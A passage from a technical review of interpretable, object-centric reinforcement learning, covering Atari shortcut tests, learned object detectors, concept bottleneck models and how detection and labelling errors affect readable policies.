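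A second repair kept the opponent in the inputs but changed the reward. Delfosse and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the height of the ball. This was mainly to speed up early learning, because an untrained agent moving at random needs about 2,200 steps to score a point. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent either. Deleting the input gives a stronger assurance because it holds for every tree that training could produce, while the effect of a reward has to be checked in each agent.

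### Simplified games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) examines how common shortcuts like the one found in Pong are. It uses HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 modified versions of 33 Atari games. The modifications overwrite the game's memory while it runs. In one version of Pong, the code checks the byte for the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent, resets the opponent's paddle to its previous height. The opponent then stands still, so its height no longer indicates where the ball is.

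Most of the modifications make a game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. This matters because an agent that fails on a harder game may simply not be good enough. To check this, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people each practise one of 15 games and then play both the original and a modified version. Scores rose on 13 games. They fell slightly on Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and more clearly on Ms. Pac-Man, where it altered the maze.

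The table gives scores before and after a modification for a network that plays from pixels, for a network that receives only an image marking where the objects are, and for people.

| Game and change | Pixel network | Object-mask network | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing: player turns red | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 | −3 → −1 |
| Freeway: all cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 | 18 → 36 |
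| Frostbite: ice floes stand still in line | 301 → 9 | 290 → 4 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 8,425 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Pong: opponent stops after its shot | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 | −15 → −12 |

The first two changes are purely visual and barely affect the object-mask network. Blüml and colleagues found the same for object-centric agents in general. A new colour does not change the positions in z, so an agent with memory features chooses the same actions unless its program uses colour as a feature. Delfosse and colleagues removed colour as a feature from their guided SCoBots for all nine games.

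Most of the object-centric agents, however, lost much of their score when the game's behavior changed. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, the object-mask network could no longer get it across when the traffic stopped. Pong is a partial exception in the table, since the object-mask network still beat the modified opponent.

SCoBots' performance fell less than the other agents', by about 20% overall and by less than 30% on nine of the 15 games. But Emunds and colleagues report that SCoBots scored 0 on Seaquest without enemies, compared with 1,055 on the normal game, and 0 on Kangaroo without dangers, compared with 2,777. In Seaquest, the player can earn points by shooting enemies or by bringing divers to the surface, so the score of 0 without enemies suggests that the agent had learned only to shoot.

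Blüml and colleagues interpret the losses as evidence that agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. This is well supported for Pong, because the tree, the correlation and the modified games all point to the same shortcut. For many of the other games, the scores show only that the agent's strategy depends on something that changed. An agent that has never met a stationary car may fail because its training didn't determine what to do there, even if it never relied on a particular misleading cue. With a tree, a reader can at least trace the path and see which feature caused the action.

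Emunds and colleagues report better results with NEXUS, their system that combines readable rules with neural skills. When enemies were removed from Seaquest, the average score of the version with purely symbolic rules rose from 2,229 to 9,417, while that of a neural agent trained on the same object descriptions fell from 915 to 0. They attribute this to the rules, which stop selecting the fighting skill when no enemy is nearby and a diver is available. In Kangaroo, however, the same version's progress up the platforms fell from 84% to 52%. The rules also contain knowledge that the other agents lacked, because a language model drafted them from the game's manual and the researchers then corrected the thresholds and priorities by hand.

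### Simulated detection errors

All these results depend on features that are almost perfectly accurate. To test the effect of less reliable perception, Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots with artificial errors. They gave each detection a 5% chance of being dropped and added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 pixels to each coordinate. They based these values on the measured performance of a learned detector. The agents did about as well as with clean features on every game except Kangaroo.

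However, the agents in this test used the small neural network to select actions, not the distilled tree, so the result doesn't show that the tree can cope with the same errors. The robustness figures that Bastani and colleagues computed for their Pong tree give some reason to doubt it, since even the largest guaranteed an unchanged action only for errors of up to 2.8 units. If those units are pixels, noise with a standard deviation of 3 would move a single coordinate by more than that about 35% of the time. A larger error doesn't always change the action, and one wrong move may not lose the point, so only a test with trees could show how much the noise matters.

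Random noise is also a mild kind of error, because it tends to average out over successive frames. A learned detector may instead fail whenever a certain situation occurs, such as the ball passing in front of a paddle, and would then give the policy the same wrong value every time.

Emunds and colleagues ran a similar test on NEXUS, with a 10% chance of missing an object and again 3 pixels of noise. A missed object kept its last known position, as it would with a tracker that fills in gaps. When the errors appeared only after training, every method lost much of its score on Seaquest, although the versions with rules still rescued relatively many divers. When the errors were also present during training, NEXUS lost little. On Kangaroo, scores even rose in some cases, possibly because the noise made the agents explore more and rely less on coincidences in the training games.

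Apart from this test, NEXUS receives its objects directly from the simulator, as SCoBots do.

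## Object detectors learned from images

When no simulator supplies the objects, the perception module f has to learn to find them in images. To avoid drawing boxes by hand, several groups have trained detectors with few or no labels and passed their output to readable policies. Such a detector can miss, misplace or mislabel objects. Mislabeling an object changes what the program means without changing its text.

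### Finding objects by redrawing the image

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *SPACE*, describe a network that learns to find objects by reconstructing images. It divides the image into a grid in which each cell can hold at most one nearby object. For each cell it computes four quantities:

- "presence", which is whether the cell holds an object at all
- "where", the object's position and size
- "depth", which determines what is in front when objects overlap
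- "what", a list of numbers that encodes the object's appearance and outline

Another network draws each object from its "what" numbers and pastes it in at its "where" position, and a separate module fills in the background. Training adjusts all the weights until the redrawn image resembles the original, while a penalty keeps the four quantities close to typical values the designers chose. Training uses no labels. The model learns to mark the ball as an object because a small patch in the right place is an easy way to reproduce the ball's pixels.

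The designers' settings therefore partly determine what counts as an object. If they set the typical object size too small, the network may cover one large object with several boxes, and if they set it too large, it may miss small objects. SPACE marks the red shields in Space Invaders and the key in Montezuma's Revenge as objects although they don't move, while an earlier detector treated them as background. Lin and colleagues think this is partly because they limited what the background module can draw. That limit may therefore determine whether a program can refer to the key.

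SPACE does badly on some simple games, including Pong. Even where it finds the objects, its "what" numbers often fail to separate one class from another. Delfosse, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Object Representation Learning via Motion and Object Continuity*, address both problems with two extra training terms. The motion term uses the pixels that change between frames to outline moving objects, and penalises the network if its "presence" and "where" values disagree with those outlines. The continuity term compares the encodings of objects in consecutive frames:

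L = Σ λ_ij · S(e_i, e′_j)

Here e_i is the encoding of object i in one frame, e′_j is the encoding of object j in the next, and S measures their similarity. The weight λ_ij is negative if j is both the closest object to i and the most similar one, and 1 otherwise. Minimizing L therefore makes encodings of what is probably the same object more similar and the encodings in all other pairs less similar.

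With both terms, the average F-score over eight Atari games rose from 38% to 85%. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that the method favours moving objects, so it does little to improve the detection of stationary ones such as ladders and locked doors.

They also tested how the remaining errors affect a policy. They trained networks to play Pong and Boxing with true object positions from the game's memory, then substituted detected positions without retraining. The average score fell from 20 to −11 in Pong and from 36 to 8.4 in Boxing. With the original SPACE, the Pong score was −21, the worst possible. A detector that looks fairly accurate can therefore still turn a winning policy into a losing one, although smoothing the positions over time, which they didn't try, might have helped.

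*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced slot attention, the main alternative to SPACE. It represents an image with a set of vectors called slots. In each round, every location in the image divides its weight among the slots, and the network updates each slot from the locations that gave it the most weight. After several rounds, each slot tends to cover one region. A slot mixes position and appearance in a single vector, so getting ball.y from it takes another step. The slots are also interchangeable, so the ball may be in slot 2 for one image and slot 5 for another, and a program can't use a slot's number to identify an object.

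### From pixels to rules

Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, put a learned detector in front of SCoBots, which until then had always taken their objects from the game's memory. Their pipeline has five steps:

1. SPACE, trained with the motion and continuity terms, finds boxes and encodings. A hand-written filter discards boxes outside the playing area.
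2. A clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the encodings into as many groups as the game has relevant object classes. Each new object gets the class of the nearest group centre.
3. A tracker links each object to the nearest one in the previous frame, which makes it possible to compute speeds.
4. The fixed functions of SCoBots calculate relations between the objects, such as distances.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a small network on these relations, and an algorithm called ECLAIRE converts it into if-then rules.

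Clustering sorts objects into numbered groups without naming them. Grandien and colleagues named the groups by comparing each group's centre with sample objects that OCAtari had labelled, and they concede that this step isn't fully unsupervised. With camera images, a person would have to label the samples.

The table gives the scores for the configuration that produced the best rules in each game. The maximum is 21 in Pong and 100 in Boxing.

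| Game | Network, true objects | Network, learned objects | Rules, true objects | Rules, learned objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.0 | 16.8 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Boxing | 93.0 | 65.0 | 91.2 | 51.8 |

In Pong, the rules scored almost as well with learned objects as with true ones. But this was the best of four configurations, which differed in network size and number of relations. In another configuration, the rules scored 10.6 with true objects and −3.8 with learned ones. Grandien and colleagues trained each network only once and averaged each score over five episodes, so the small gap in the table may be partly due to chance.

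In Boxing, replacing true objects with the learned detector's output lowered the network's score by 28 points, and converting the network into rules lowered it by another 13. With true objects, the same conversion lowered the score by less than 2 points. Rule extraction may be harder when the inputs are noisy, though the effect did not appear in Pong.

The Boxing result is surprising because the detector's F-score was higher there than in Pong, where it often missed the ball. The score counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre. This criterion may be too lenient for Boxing, since a few pixels can decide whether a punch lands.

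The Pong rules also did far better than the networks that dropped from 20 to −11, although both used the same type of detector. The systems differ in several ways, but the most likely explanation is that Grandien and colleagues trained their policies on the detector's own output. Emunds and colleagues similarly found that simulated errors did less harm when they were also present in training.

This adaptation makes the rules harder to interpret correctly. Suppose the detector always places the ball 4 pixels too low on the screen. Training will shift the thresholds to compensate, so a rule that tests whether ball.y is less than 60 will actually test whether the true value is less than 56. The policy may play well with this rule, but a reader who takes ball.y to be the ball's true position will misjudge when the rule applies.

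### How errors build up between modules

Grandien and colleagues observe that a modular design makes an agent easier to interpret and upgrade but can lead to "error accumulation". For example, to compute the ball's speed, the system has to find the ball in two frames, classify it correctly both times and link the two detections. If each of these five operations succeeds 95% of the time, and their failures are independent, the speed is based on the right detections 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of the time. A rule that compares the speeds of two objects uses the right detections for both only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time.

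Real failures are unlikely to be independent. For instance, the tracker can go wrong for many frames in a row when two objects overlap. Grandien and colleagues measured the accuracy of detection and classification but not tracking, so it isn't known how often the speeds in their rules were right.

Missing objects cause a different problem. When the detector finds no ball, every relation that involves the ball gets the value 0, which is also the correct distance between two objects at the same place. A rule that begins "if the distance between ball and player is less than 5" therefore applies both when the ball is about to hit the paddle and when the detector fails to find it. A reader of the rule would have to know this convention, which is part of f, and how often the detector misses the ball.

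The clearest case of a wrong label comes from Skiing, where a skier must pass between pairs of flags and avoid trees. The classifier labelled many trees as the player. Suppose a rule steers right if flag.x − player.x is greater than 5. With the skier at x = 60 and the flag at x = 80, the difference is 20 and the skier correctly steers right. If the classifier labels a tree at x = 100 as the player instead, the difference is −20 and the rule doesn't apply.

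The arithmetic is right in both cases. In the program, "player" refers to any object whose encoding is closest to a particular group centre, which in Skiing includes the skier and many trees. An error in identifying the player also spreads further than an error about a flag, because the pipeline measures many relations from the player and uses distance from the player to decide which tree is first and which is second.

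Skiing's rewards come too late for standard methods, so Grandien and colleagues didn't train a policy for it, and the practical effect of this confusion is unknown. A policy trained on such labels might fail, or it might learn rules that work on average over skiers and trees, which would be harder to recognise as wrong.

### A detector that reward adjusts

Grandien and colleagues keep the detector fixed while the policy learns, but Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let it change in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*. To build the detector for their system, INSIGHT, Luo, Zhang and colleagues recorded 10,000 frames of a neural agent playing each game. They used one vision foundation model (a large network trained on a broad collection of images) to outline the objects and another to track them, then trained a small network to predict the resulting boxes.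 The small network uses the last four frames to estimate which objects are present, where their centres are and how large they are.

The policy is an equation that computes a score for each action from the coordinates, using only sums, products, squares, cubes and constants. Learning such an equation directly from reward proved difficult, so a neural policy explores the game and the equation imitates it. The neural policy shares its first layers with the detector. Training minimises

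L = L_reward + L_imitation + λ₁ · L_sparse + λ₂ · L_boxes,

where L_sparse pushes the equation's coefficients towards zero and L_boxes keeps the coordinates close to the foundation models' boxes. The other two terms can also change the detector, and neither compares a coordinate with the position of an object.

Luo and colleagues compared INSIGHT with a version whose detector stayed frozen after its initial training. The table gives the average coordinate error in hundredths of the screen's width or height. The relevant objects are those that matter to the policy's equation.

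| Game | All objects, frozen | All objects, adjusted | Relevant objects, frozen | Relevant objects, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.8 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| BeamRider | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Enduro | 12.7 | 13.5 | 12.2 | 6.7 |
| Space Invaders | 9.9 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 |
| Freeway | 15.7 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Qbert | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Seaquest | 4.1 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Breakout | 4.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.4 |
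| Ms. Pac-Man | 6.5 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 4.3 |

Adjustment reduced the error on relevant objects in eight of the nine games. But the average error over all objects rose in seven games, sometimes only slightly, so the detector probably became less accurate on objects the policy ignores. This is a sensible trade for playing the game, but it matters if someone later edits the equation to use one of those objects or reuses the detector for another policy.

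In the version without imitation, the errors on relevant objects and on all objects are identical in most games, which suggests that Luo and colleagues took the relevant objects from each version's own equation. If so, some of the improvement on relevant objects may have come from the adjusted system learning to rely on objects that are easier to locate.

Breakout is the exception, and it shows most clearly that a high score is weak evidence of accurate coordinates. The error on relevant objects more than doubled, yet INSIGHT scored 409.6, well above the 259.6 of a neural agent with the same architecture. In Freeway the error fell but remained very large, at 14.8 hundredths, which is about 24 pixels across or 31 down on a 160-by-210-pixel screen. The game's ten lanes are at most 21 pixels high, so a vertical error of that size would put a car in the wrong lane. INSIGHT still scored 32.7,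 above the human reference score of 29.6.

The errors in the table are also measured against the foundation models' boxes, which are sometimes wrong. Compared with OCAtari's object lists, the boxes had an F-score of 97.5% in Pong and 86.5% in Space Invaders but only 46.5% in Ms. Pac-Man.

### What the equation and its explanation showed

The equation for Pong revealed how the policy works, even though the coordinates were imperfect. Luo and colleagues found that one decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, the same shortcut found in the SCoBots tree. Their printed policy supports this, since one of its formulas for staying still has more than 20 terms and none uses the ball. Apart from a constant, the terms all use the heights of the two paddles over the last four frames.

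An equation with so many terms is hard for a person to interpret, so Luo and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write explanations. They gave it the equation, the coordinate values and the sensitivity of the action to each coordinate. The explanation correctly identified the opponent's paddle as influential and described the ball's movement, but it misdescribed the agent's own paddle. Luo and colleagues suggest that fluctuating coordinates may have caused the error.

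This is plausible because the language model had to infer movement from differences between frames. If a stationary paddle has predicted heights of 0.500, 0.504 and 0.509, it seems to be moving down. These differences are smaller than the average error of 0.013 that remained in Pong after adjustment. The explanation could therefore match the numbers that the equation received but be false about the game, and a reader would have to look at the screen to find the mistake.

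### Frozen or adjusted perception

Freezing the detector makes it easier to rely on the names in a program. Policy training then doesn't change how the detector maps images to outputs, so one set of accuracy tests applies to every policy built on it, and ball.y refers to the same quantity in every program that uses it. However, freezing the detector lowered INSIGHT's scores in all five games of the main comparison, and Luo and colleagues report similar findings in the other four games.

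A detector with frozen weights can become unreliable as the policy improves. Grandien and colleagues trained theirs on frames from a player that moved at random, and they warn that some objects appear only after a player has reached a certain point in the game. A good policy may spend most of its time on screens unlike those in the training data, where the detector's measured accuracy no longer applies.

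Adjustment by reward can correct some of these errors, because it continues on the screens that the policy reaches. But it ties the meaning of each name to one training run, and the Breakout figures show that it doesn't always make the coordinates more accurate. The box term limits how far the coordinates can drift. Penkov and Ramamoorthy's method has no such term, so nothing in it keeps reward from giving names the wrong meanings.

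Another option is to fine-tune the detector on labelled images from the place where the agent will work. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025), a study of robots that search buildings for a given object, reports that such fine-tuning consistently improved results. It also found that detection errors passed directly into the robot's map and from there into its decisions. Labelling images takes effort, but it improves the detector without making it less clear which object each name refers to.

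A frozen detector, ideally fine-tuned on labels, is the safer choice if a person will read or verify the program. If the detector has to be trained with reward, designers can freeze it after training, remeasure its error on each object, and then extract the final program. Luo and colleagues' tables are a good model for this measurement, but the comparison should use true positions where available.

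### Beyond simple games

Pong has three moving objects on a plain background. Recent results on object discovery in more complex images are mixed.

Finding object outlines has become much easier. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared slot-based methods with general segmentation models on computer-generated scenes of 11 to 23 realistic objects. The score is the average overlap between each true object and the predicted outline that best matches it, with 100 being perfect. The best slot-based method scored 29.9, while two segmentation models that had never been trained on such scenes scored 63.8 and 69.7. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that these models have largely solved the problem of separating a scene into objects.

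Choosing the right outline is still difficult. In image classification tests, Rubinstein and colleagues got some of their best results by using the correct answer to select the relevant object, which no deployed system could do. INSIGHT has the same problem in Ms. Pac-Man, where a program must identify which outline is the ghost. The foundation models found 97.8% of the objects on OCAtari's list, but only 30.5% of the things they outlined were on it.

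A more basic difficulty for methods that learn by reconstruction is that different ways of dividing an image into objects can all reproduce it, according to Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) in *Object-Centric Learning for Part-Whole Hierarchies*. A chair, for example, can be one object, or a back, a seat and legs, or many small surfaces. When they raised the number of slots from 7 to 35, the overlap score fell from 28.0 to 22.9 on one set of annotated photographs and rose from 18.2 to 23.1 on another. Two models they built to find parts of objects located only about 2% of the annotated parts. They point out that a slot can be useful for reconstruction without matching anything a person would name.

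Even when a slot covers an object, it may not represent the object well. In *Lost in the Slots*, Dey, Sahdev and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the category and position of objects in photographs from their slots. With seven slots, the recovered coordinates explained only about half of the variance in the true ones. If objects were spread evenly over a picture, this would leave a typical error of about a fifth of its width. With 144 slots, the coordinates explained between 66% and 69% of the variance, and the category was right 69% of the time. A program could avoid some of the position error by using the slot's outline instead of its vector, but it would still need the vector for the category.

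Standard tests can hide such failures. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) criticise scoring where an object is separately from what the representation contains about it, and propose a joint measure. A joint measure is closer to what a program requires, since a test on player.x fails if either the label or the position is wrong. Good reconstruction also isn't enough for control. In *When Object-Centric World Models Meet Policy Learning* (2025), a model that reconstructed and predicted scenes well sometimes led to unstable policy learning in phases of a task with many interactions.

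These photograph studies don't involve programmatic policies, and object-centric game agents still often avoid the problem. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) name a current segmentation model as a possible source of objects, but their Atari agents get objects from OCAtari. Their method replaces each object's screen position with its position relative to an anchor, usually the player, which roughly doubled the score of one type of agent. The method assumes the system can always locate the anchor. If a detector like the one in Skiing labelled a single tree as the player, every coordinate the policy receives would shift.

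## Concept layers trained on human labels

The detectors in the previous section learned with few or no labels, so someone had to name their outputs afterwards. In a concept bottleneck, people first choose the names and label examples, and training then fits the perception module f to those labels. The names have a definite meaning from the start, but the outputs of f can still fail to match it after training.

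### The bottleneck and how to train it

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a network in two parts. The first predicts a list of human-named concepts from the input, and the second computes the output from those predictions alone. This is the structure P(f(x)) again, except that P is usually a neural network too. They tested it on knee X-rays, where the system grades arthritis from ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour. They compared three training schemes:

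- **Independent:** f learns to predict the concept labels, and P learns to predict the output from the true concepts. P meets f's mistakes only when the finished system runs.
- **Sequential:** f learns first, and P then learns from f's predictions, so it can adapt to f's mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn at once by minimising L_output + λ · L_concept, where λ sets how much concept errors count.

Joint training approaches the sequential scheme as λ grows. When λ falls to zero, the system becomes an ordinary network, and the units in its concept layer are no longer trained to match the concepts they are named after.

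On the birds, the joint model misclassified 19.9% of photographs and the other two models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. All three got only about 3% of the concepts wrong. But Koh and colleagues had cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. If most crows had black wings, they labelled every crow as having black wings, so a label described the species more than the photograph. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, also trained a model on the original labels. Given the true concepts, that model identified only 37% of the birds, compared with 99% for a model trained and tested on the cleaned labels.

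For policies, reward takes the place of labelled outputs. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, minimise

L = L_reward + λ · L_concept.

Both terms change f, so a small λ lets training move ball.y away from the ball's true height whenever that makes P's task easier. Joint training may also put extra information into the concept values, as *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports for image classifiers.

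### Training with few labels

Joint training of a policy needs concept labels for every state the agent visits, which means millions of labels. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduce this to a few hundred or a few thousand. They divide the label budget over several rounds, each with four steps:

1. Run the current policy and keep each visited state with a small probability, usually 10%. Consecutive frames are almost identical, so this thinning gives a more varied set.
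2. Train five separate concept detectors on the labels collected so far, and request labels for the states on which they disagree most.
3. Continue training f on the enlarged set of labels.
4. Freeze f, so that reward cannot change the concepts, and train P by reinforcement learning.

For a concept with discrete values, disagreement is 1 minus the share of detectors that output the most common value. If the five detectors predict ball positions of 60, 60, 60, 61 and 75, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For continuous values, Ye and colleagues use the variance of the five predictions.

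The rounds matter because, as Grandien and colleagues noted, a player that moves at random may never reach some parts of a game. On a pole-balancing task played from images, one round gave 53% of the best possible reward and four rounds gave 100%. In DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, leaving out the thinning reduced the reward from 99% to 78% and raised the concept error from 5% to 20%.

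The table compares the number of labelled frames with the number that joint training used. Concept error is the share of wrong values, except in pole balancing, where it is the mean squared error.

| Environment | Frames labelled | Frames labelled, joint training | Share of best reward | Concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 0.02 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 0.05 |
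| Moving obstacles | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 0.00 |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 0.05 |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 0.24 |

The labels in these runs came from the simulators, which stood in for a careful human. The budgets understate the work a person would have to do, because each labelled frame needs a value for every concept. Pong has seven concepts, so 5,000 frames require 35,000 values. These concepts follow the state that Bastani and colleagues used and include the paddle's jerk, which a person could hardly estimate by eye.

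### High reward with wrong concepts

Ye and colleagues' results in Pong show that reward and concept accuracy are only loosely connected. With 1,000 labelled frames, the policy reached 99% of the best reward, about 20.6 points, while 65% of its concept values were wrong. With 3,000 frames, the reward was 100% of the best and the concept error was 43%. Using 5,000 frames did not improve the reward further but reduced the error to 24%, though the error varied widely between training runs.

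The way accuracy is measured accounts for some of the errors. In Pong, a ball coordinate that is off by one counts as wrong, whereas Ye and colleagues allow an error of 5 pixels in Boxing. *VS-Bench* (2025), a test for models that read images and text, gives full credit for any Pong position within a radius of 10. Many of the errors might count as correct by that standard. The policy may also have little use for some concepts, such as jerk.

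Comparing two other Pong detectors suggests that the size of the errors matters more than their number. The first learned from 1,000 correctly labelled frames, all from the start of training. It got 74% of the values wrong, but its policy earned 91% of the best reward. The second learned from 5,000 frames labelled by the language model GPT-4o. It got 71% of the values wrong, and its policy earned 13% of the best reward. Presumably the first detector's wrong values were usually closer to the correct ones.

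As with INSIGHT in Breakout, a high reward is weak evidence that ball.y is accurate, and the exact-match error is not much better evidence. Each concept's average error in pixels, like the coordinate errors that Luo and colleagues report, would be more useful.

### Vision-language models as labellers

Ye and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o, a vision-language model that answers questions about images, could replace human labellers. It got 30% of the values wrong in DoorKey and 87% in Pong. In DoorKey it was wrong 38% of the time about whether the door was open, and in Pong it almost never gave the exact position of the ball. The detector f trained on its DoorKey labels had nearly the same error rate, 31%, so it had learned GPT-4o's mistakes along with the concepts. The policy still earned 83% of the best reward.

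Labelling accuracy depends strongly on the kind of image. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compared labels from several models with reference labels. The best model exceeded 90% on both precision and recall for bird photographs, and 67% for photographs of celebrities. On simple computer-generated shapes, the best barely exceeded 30%. A model that labels one set of images well therefore needs to be checked again on each new set.

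Newer labellers can support a working robot. For *ConceptTree*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 answer between 11 and 21 yes-or-no questions about camera images of a robot arm, such as whether the bread is inside the microwave. They trained a small detector on the answers, and trained a decision tree to select the robot's next skill from the detector's output. On three of four household tasks, the tree selected an average of 85% to 95% of the skill sequence correctly before its first mistake. On the fourth, making coffee, the average was 37%.

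Their evidence for the labels' quality is indirect. When they replaced GPT-5.1's answers with similarity scores from an older model, the policies became much worse and the trees much larger. They acknowledge that the labels may be unreliable for subtle visual states. They also told GPT-5.1 to answer "false" whenever it was uncertain, so a "false" for "bread inside microwave" can mean either that the bread is elsewhere or that the camera doesn't show it clearly. To save money, they labelled only the first of every 50 frames and copied the answers to the rest, even though the scene may have changed.

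Wen and colleagues also varied how strongly the correct skill shaped the concept values alongside the labels. More weight on the skill raised the score on the coffee task from 44% to 80%, but lowered it from 95% to about 75% on a task with a can of cola. They suggest that this weight can "over-distort the concept space", which is also the danger of a small λ in joint training. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) uses one remedy for poor labels, which is to add a few human ones.

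### The intervention test

In an intervention, a person overwrites a concept value and observes how the output changes. In an example from Wen and colleagues, the bread was already in the microwave, but the detector's value for "bread inside microwave" was 0.555, below the tree's threshold of 0.578, so the tree chose to open the door. When they set the value to 1, the tree correctly chose to close the door.

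Ye and colleagues ran the test on a larger scale. In four environments they added artificial errors to the concepts, for example by changing each discrete value with a probability of 20%, and the reward fell sharply. They then restored the true values one concept at a time, starting with the most useful, and the reward rose again. This shows that P uses the concepts and plays well when they are right. But the errors were random and were added to f's output, so the test provides little evidence about the mistakes f itself makes.

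Correcting a system's own mistakes is a more informative test, partly because it can fail. Koh and colleagues found that correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in X-ray grading from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. In a joint model with λ = 0.01, however, replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values made the grading slightly worse, because P had learned to use values that no longer matched the concepts' names. The same test would be useful on the Pong policy whose concepts were 65% wrong. If true values lowered its score, its rules would depend on the detector's errors.

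Koh and colleagues stress that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the object that value describes. Setting ball.y to 60 shows what P does with that number. Because the intervention skips f, it doesn't show what the whole system does when the ball is actually at 60.

### Named inputs without a readable program

In Ye and colleagues' system, P is a neural network with two layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A reader knows which quantities the action depends on but has no readable rule for how it depends on them. Earlier sections covered the opposite case, in which the rules were readable but the inputs were in doubt. Interventions can show how the network responds to particular values but cannot cover every combination.

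The network could serve as an expert for distillation into a tree, as in SCoBots. Wen and colleagues train a tree directly on the concept values, and on three of their four tasks it outperformed a linear classifier using the same concepts. Its conditions are still easy to misread. In another of their examples, the tree treats a cabinet door as open if the detector's value is above 0.29. Someone who read the value as a probability would set the threshold at 0.5, and would also have thought that 0.555 meant the bread was in the microwave. Training fitted the thresholds to the detector's output, as can also happen with rules trained on a detector's output in Pong.

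### A path around the concepts

A list of concepts may leave out something the policy needs. Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues therefore let some models pass extra, unnamed numbers to P alongside the concepts. The action becomes

a = P(f(x), r(x)),

where r(x) is called the residual. It is a side channel, since information can reach the action without passing through a named concept. They suggest that a larger residual makes a model less interpretable, because P needs the concepts less.

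The agents play tag, with a team of defenders keeping attackers away from a goal. The full set of concepts is whether an opponent is within range, the attackers' strategy, which opponent to chase, and the direction and distance of each opponent. In simulated games with two players on each side, models without the direction and distance concepts won 23% of games. Adding a residual of 23 numbers raised this to 51%, although the results varied widely between training runs. The residual evidently supplied important information, probably direction and distance, but its numbers are unlabeled.

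They then transferred the policies to real robots. The model with all five concepts and no residual won only 25% of games, partly because its estimates of the opponents' direction were typically off by more than 100 degrees. With correct values it won 95%. The model with a residual won 10%, and correcting its concepts reduced this to zero. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the second model had no direction or distance concepts to correct, but it does show the practical problem that nobody can correct a number without knowing what it stands for.

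P may rely mostly on the residual even when interventions succeed. In later work on images, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues supplied true concepts, concepts from another image chosen at random, or a random residual. The table shows the percentage of birds identified correctly.

| Model | Unchanged | True concepts | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
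| Ordinary residual | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| Residual trained to share little information with the concepts | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |

With an ordinary residual, random concepts lower accuracy by only four points, while a random residual almost destroys it. The rise from 79% to 93% with true concepts is therefore not proof that the model reasons with its concepts. Tests of a system with a side channel should use wrong values as well as right ones. The special training in the last row reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A program that reads only named features has no residual, so anyone who can see all its inputs can rule out this particular side channel.

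### Concepts without names

Some systems learn concepts without human labels. *Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) first trains a neural network to play Go on a 7×7 board, then groups the network's internal representations of board positions into 64 clusters. A new policy chooses each move from the current cluster's number alone.

Pravetz replaced the cluster number 2,500 times, which changed the chosen move 69.4% of the time. Replacing the policy's choices with random moves in cluster 16, which covers 15% of positions, lowered the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same in cluster 47, the most common cluster, lowered it by only 9.4 percentage points.

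The policy is simple enough to print as a table with 64 rows, each ranking the possible moves. A reader could check every row and still not know what kind of position belongs to cluster 16. A cluster's name also couldn't safely be reused from one version to the next, because repeating the clustering from different random starts gave groupings that agreed only modestly (0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Another agent assigned every position to a single cluster and still won 98% of its games, so winning doesn't show that the clusters distinguish anything. In Breakout the method failed completely because the clusters didn't record the ball's direction.

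People can try to name such concepts afterwards. *Escaping Local Views* (2026), which studies teams of agents in a combat game, names each learned concept after the part of the observation it helps most to reconstruct. Turning off either of two concepts reduced the win rate from 100% to zero over ten games. The policy clearly needs those concepts, but this result is not evidence that their names are accurate, because turning off a concept has the same effect whatever it is called.

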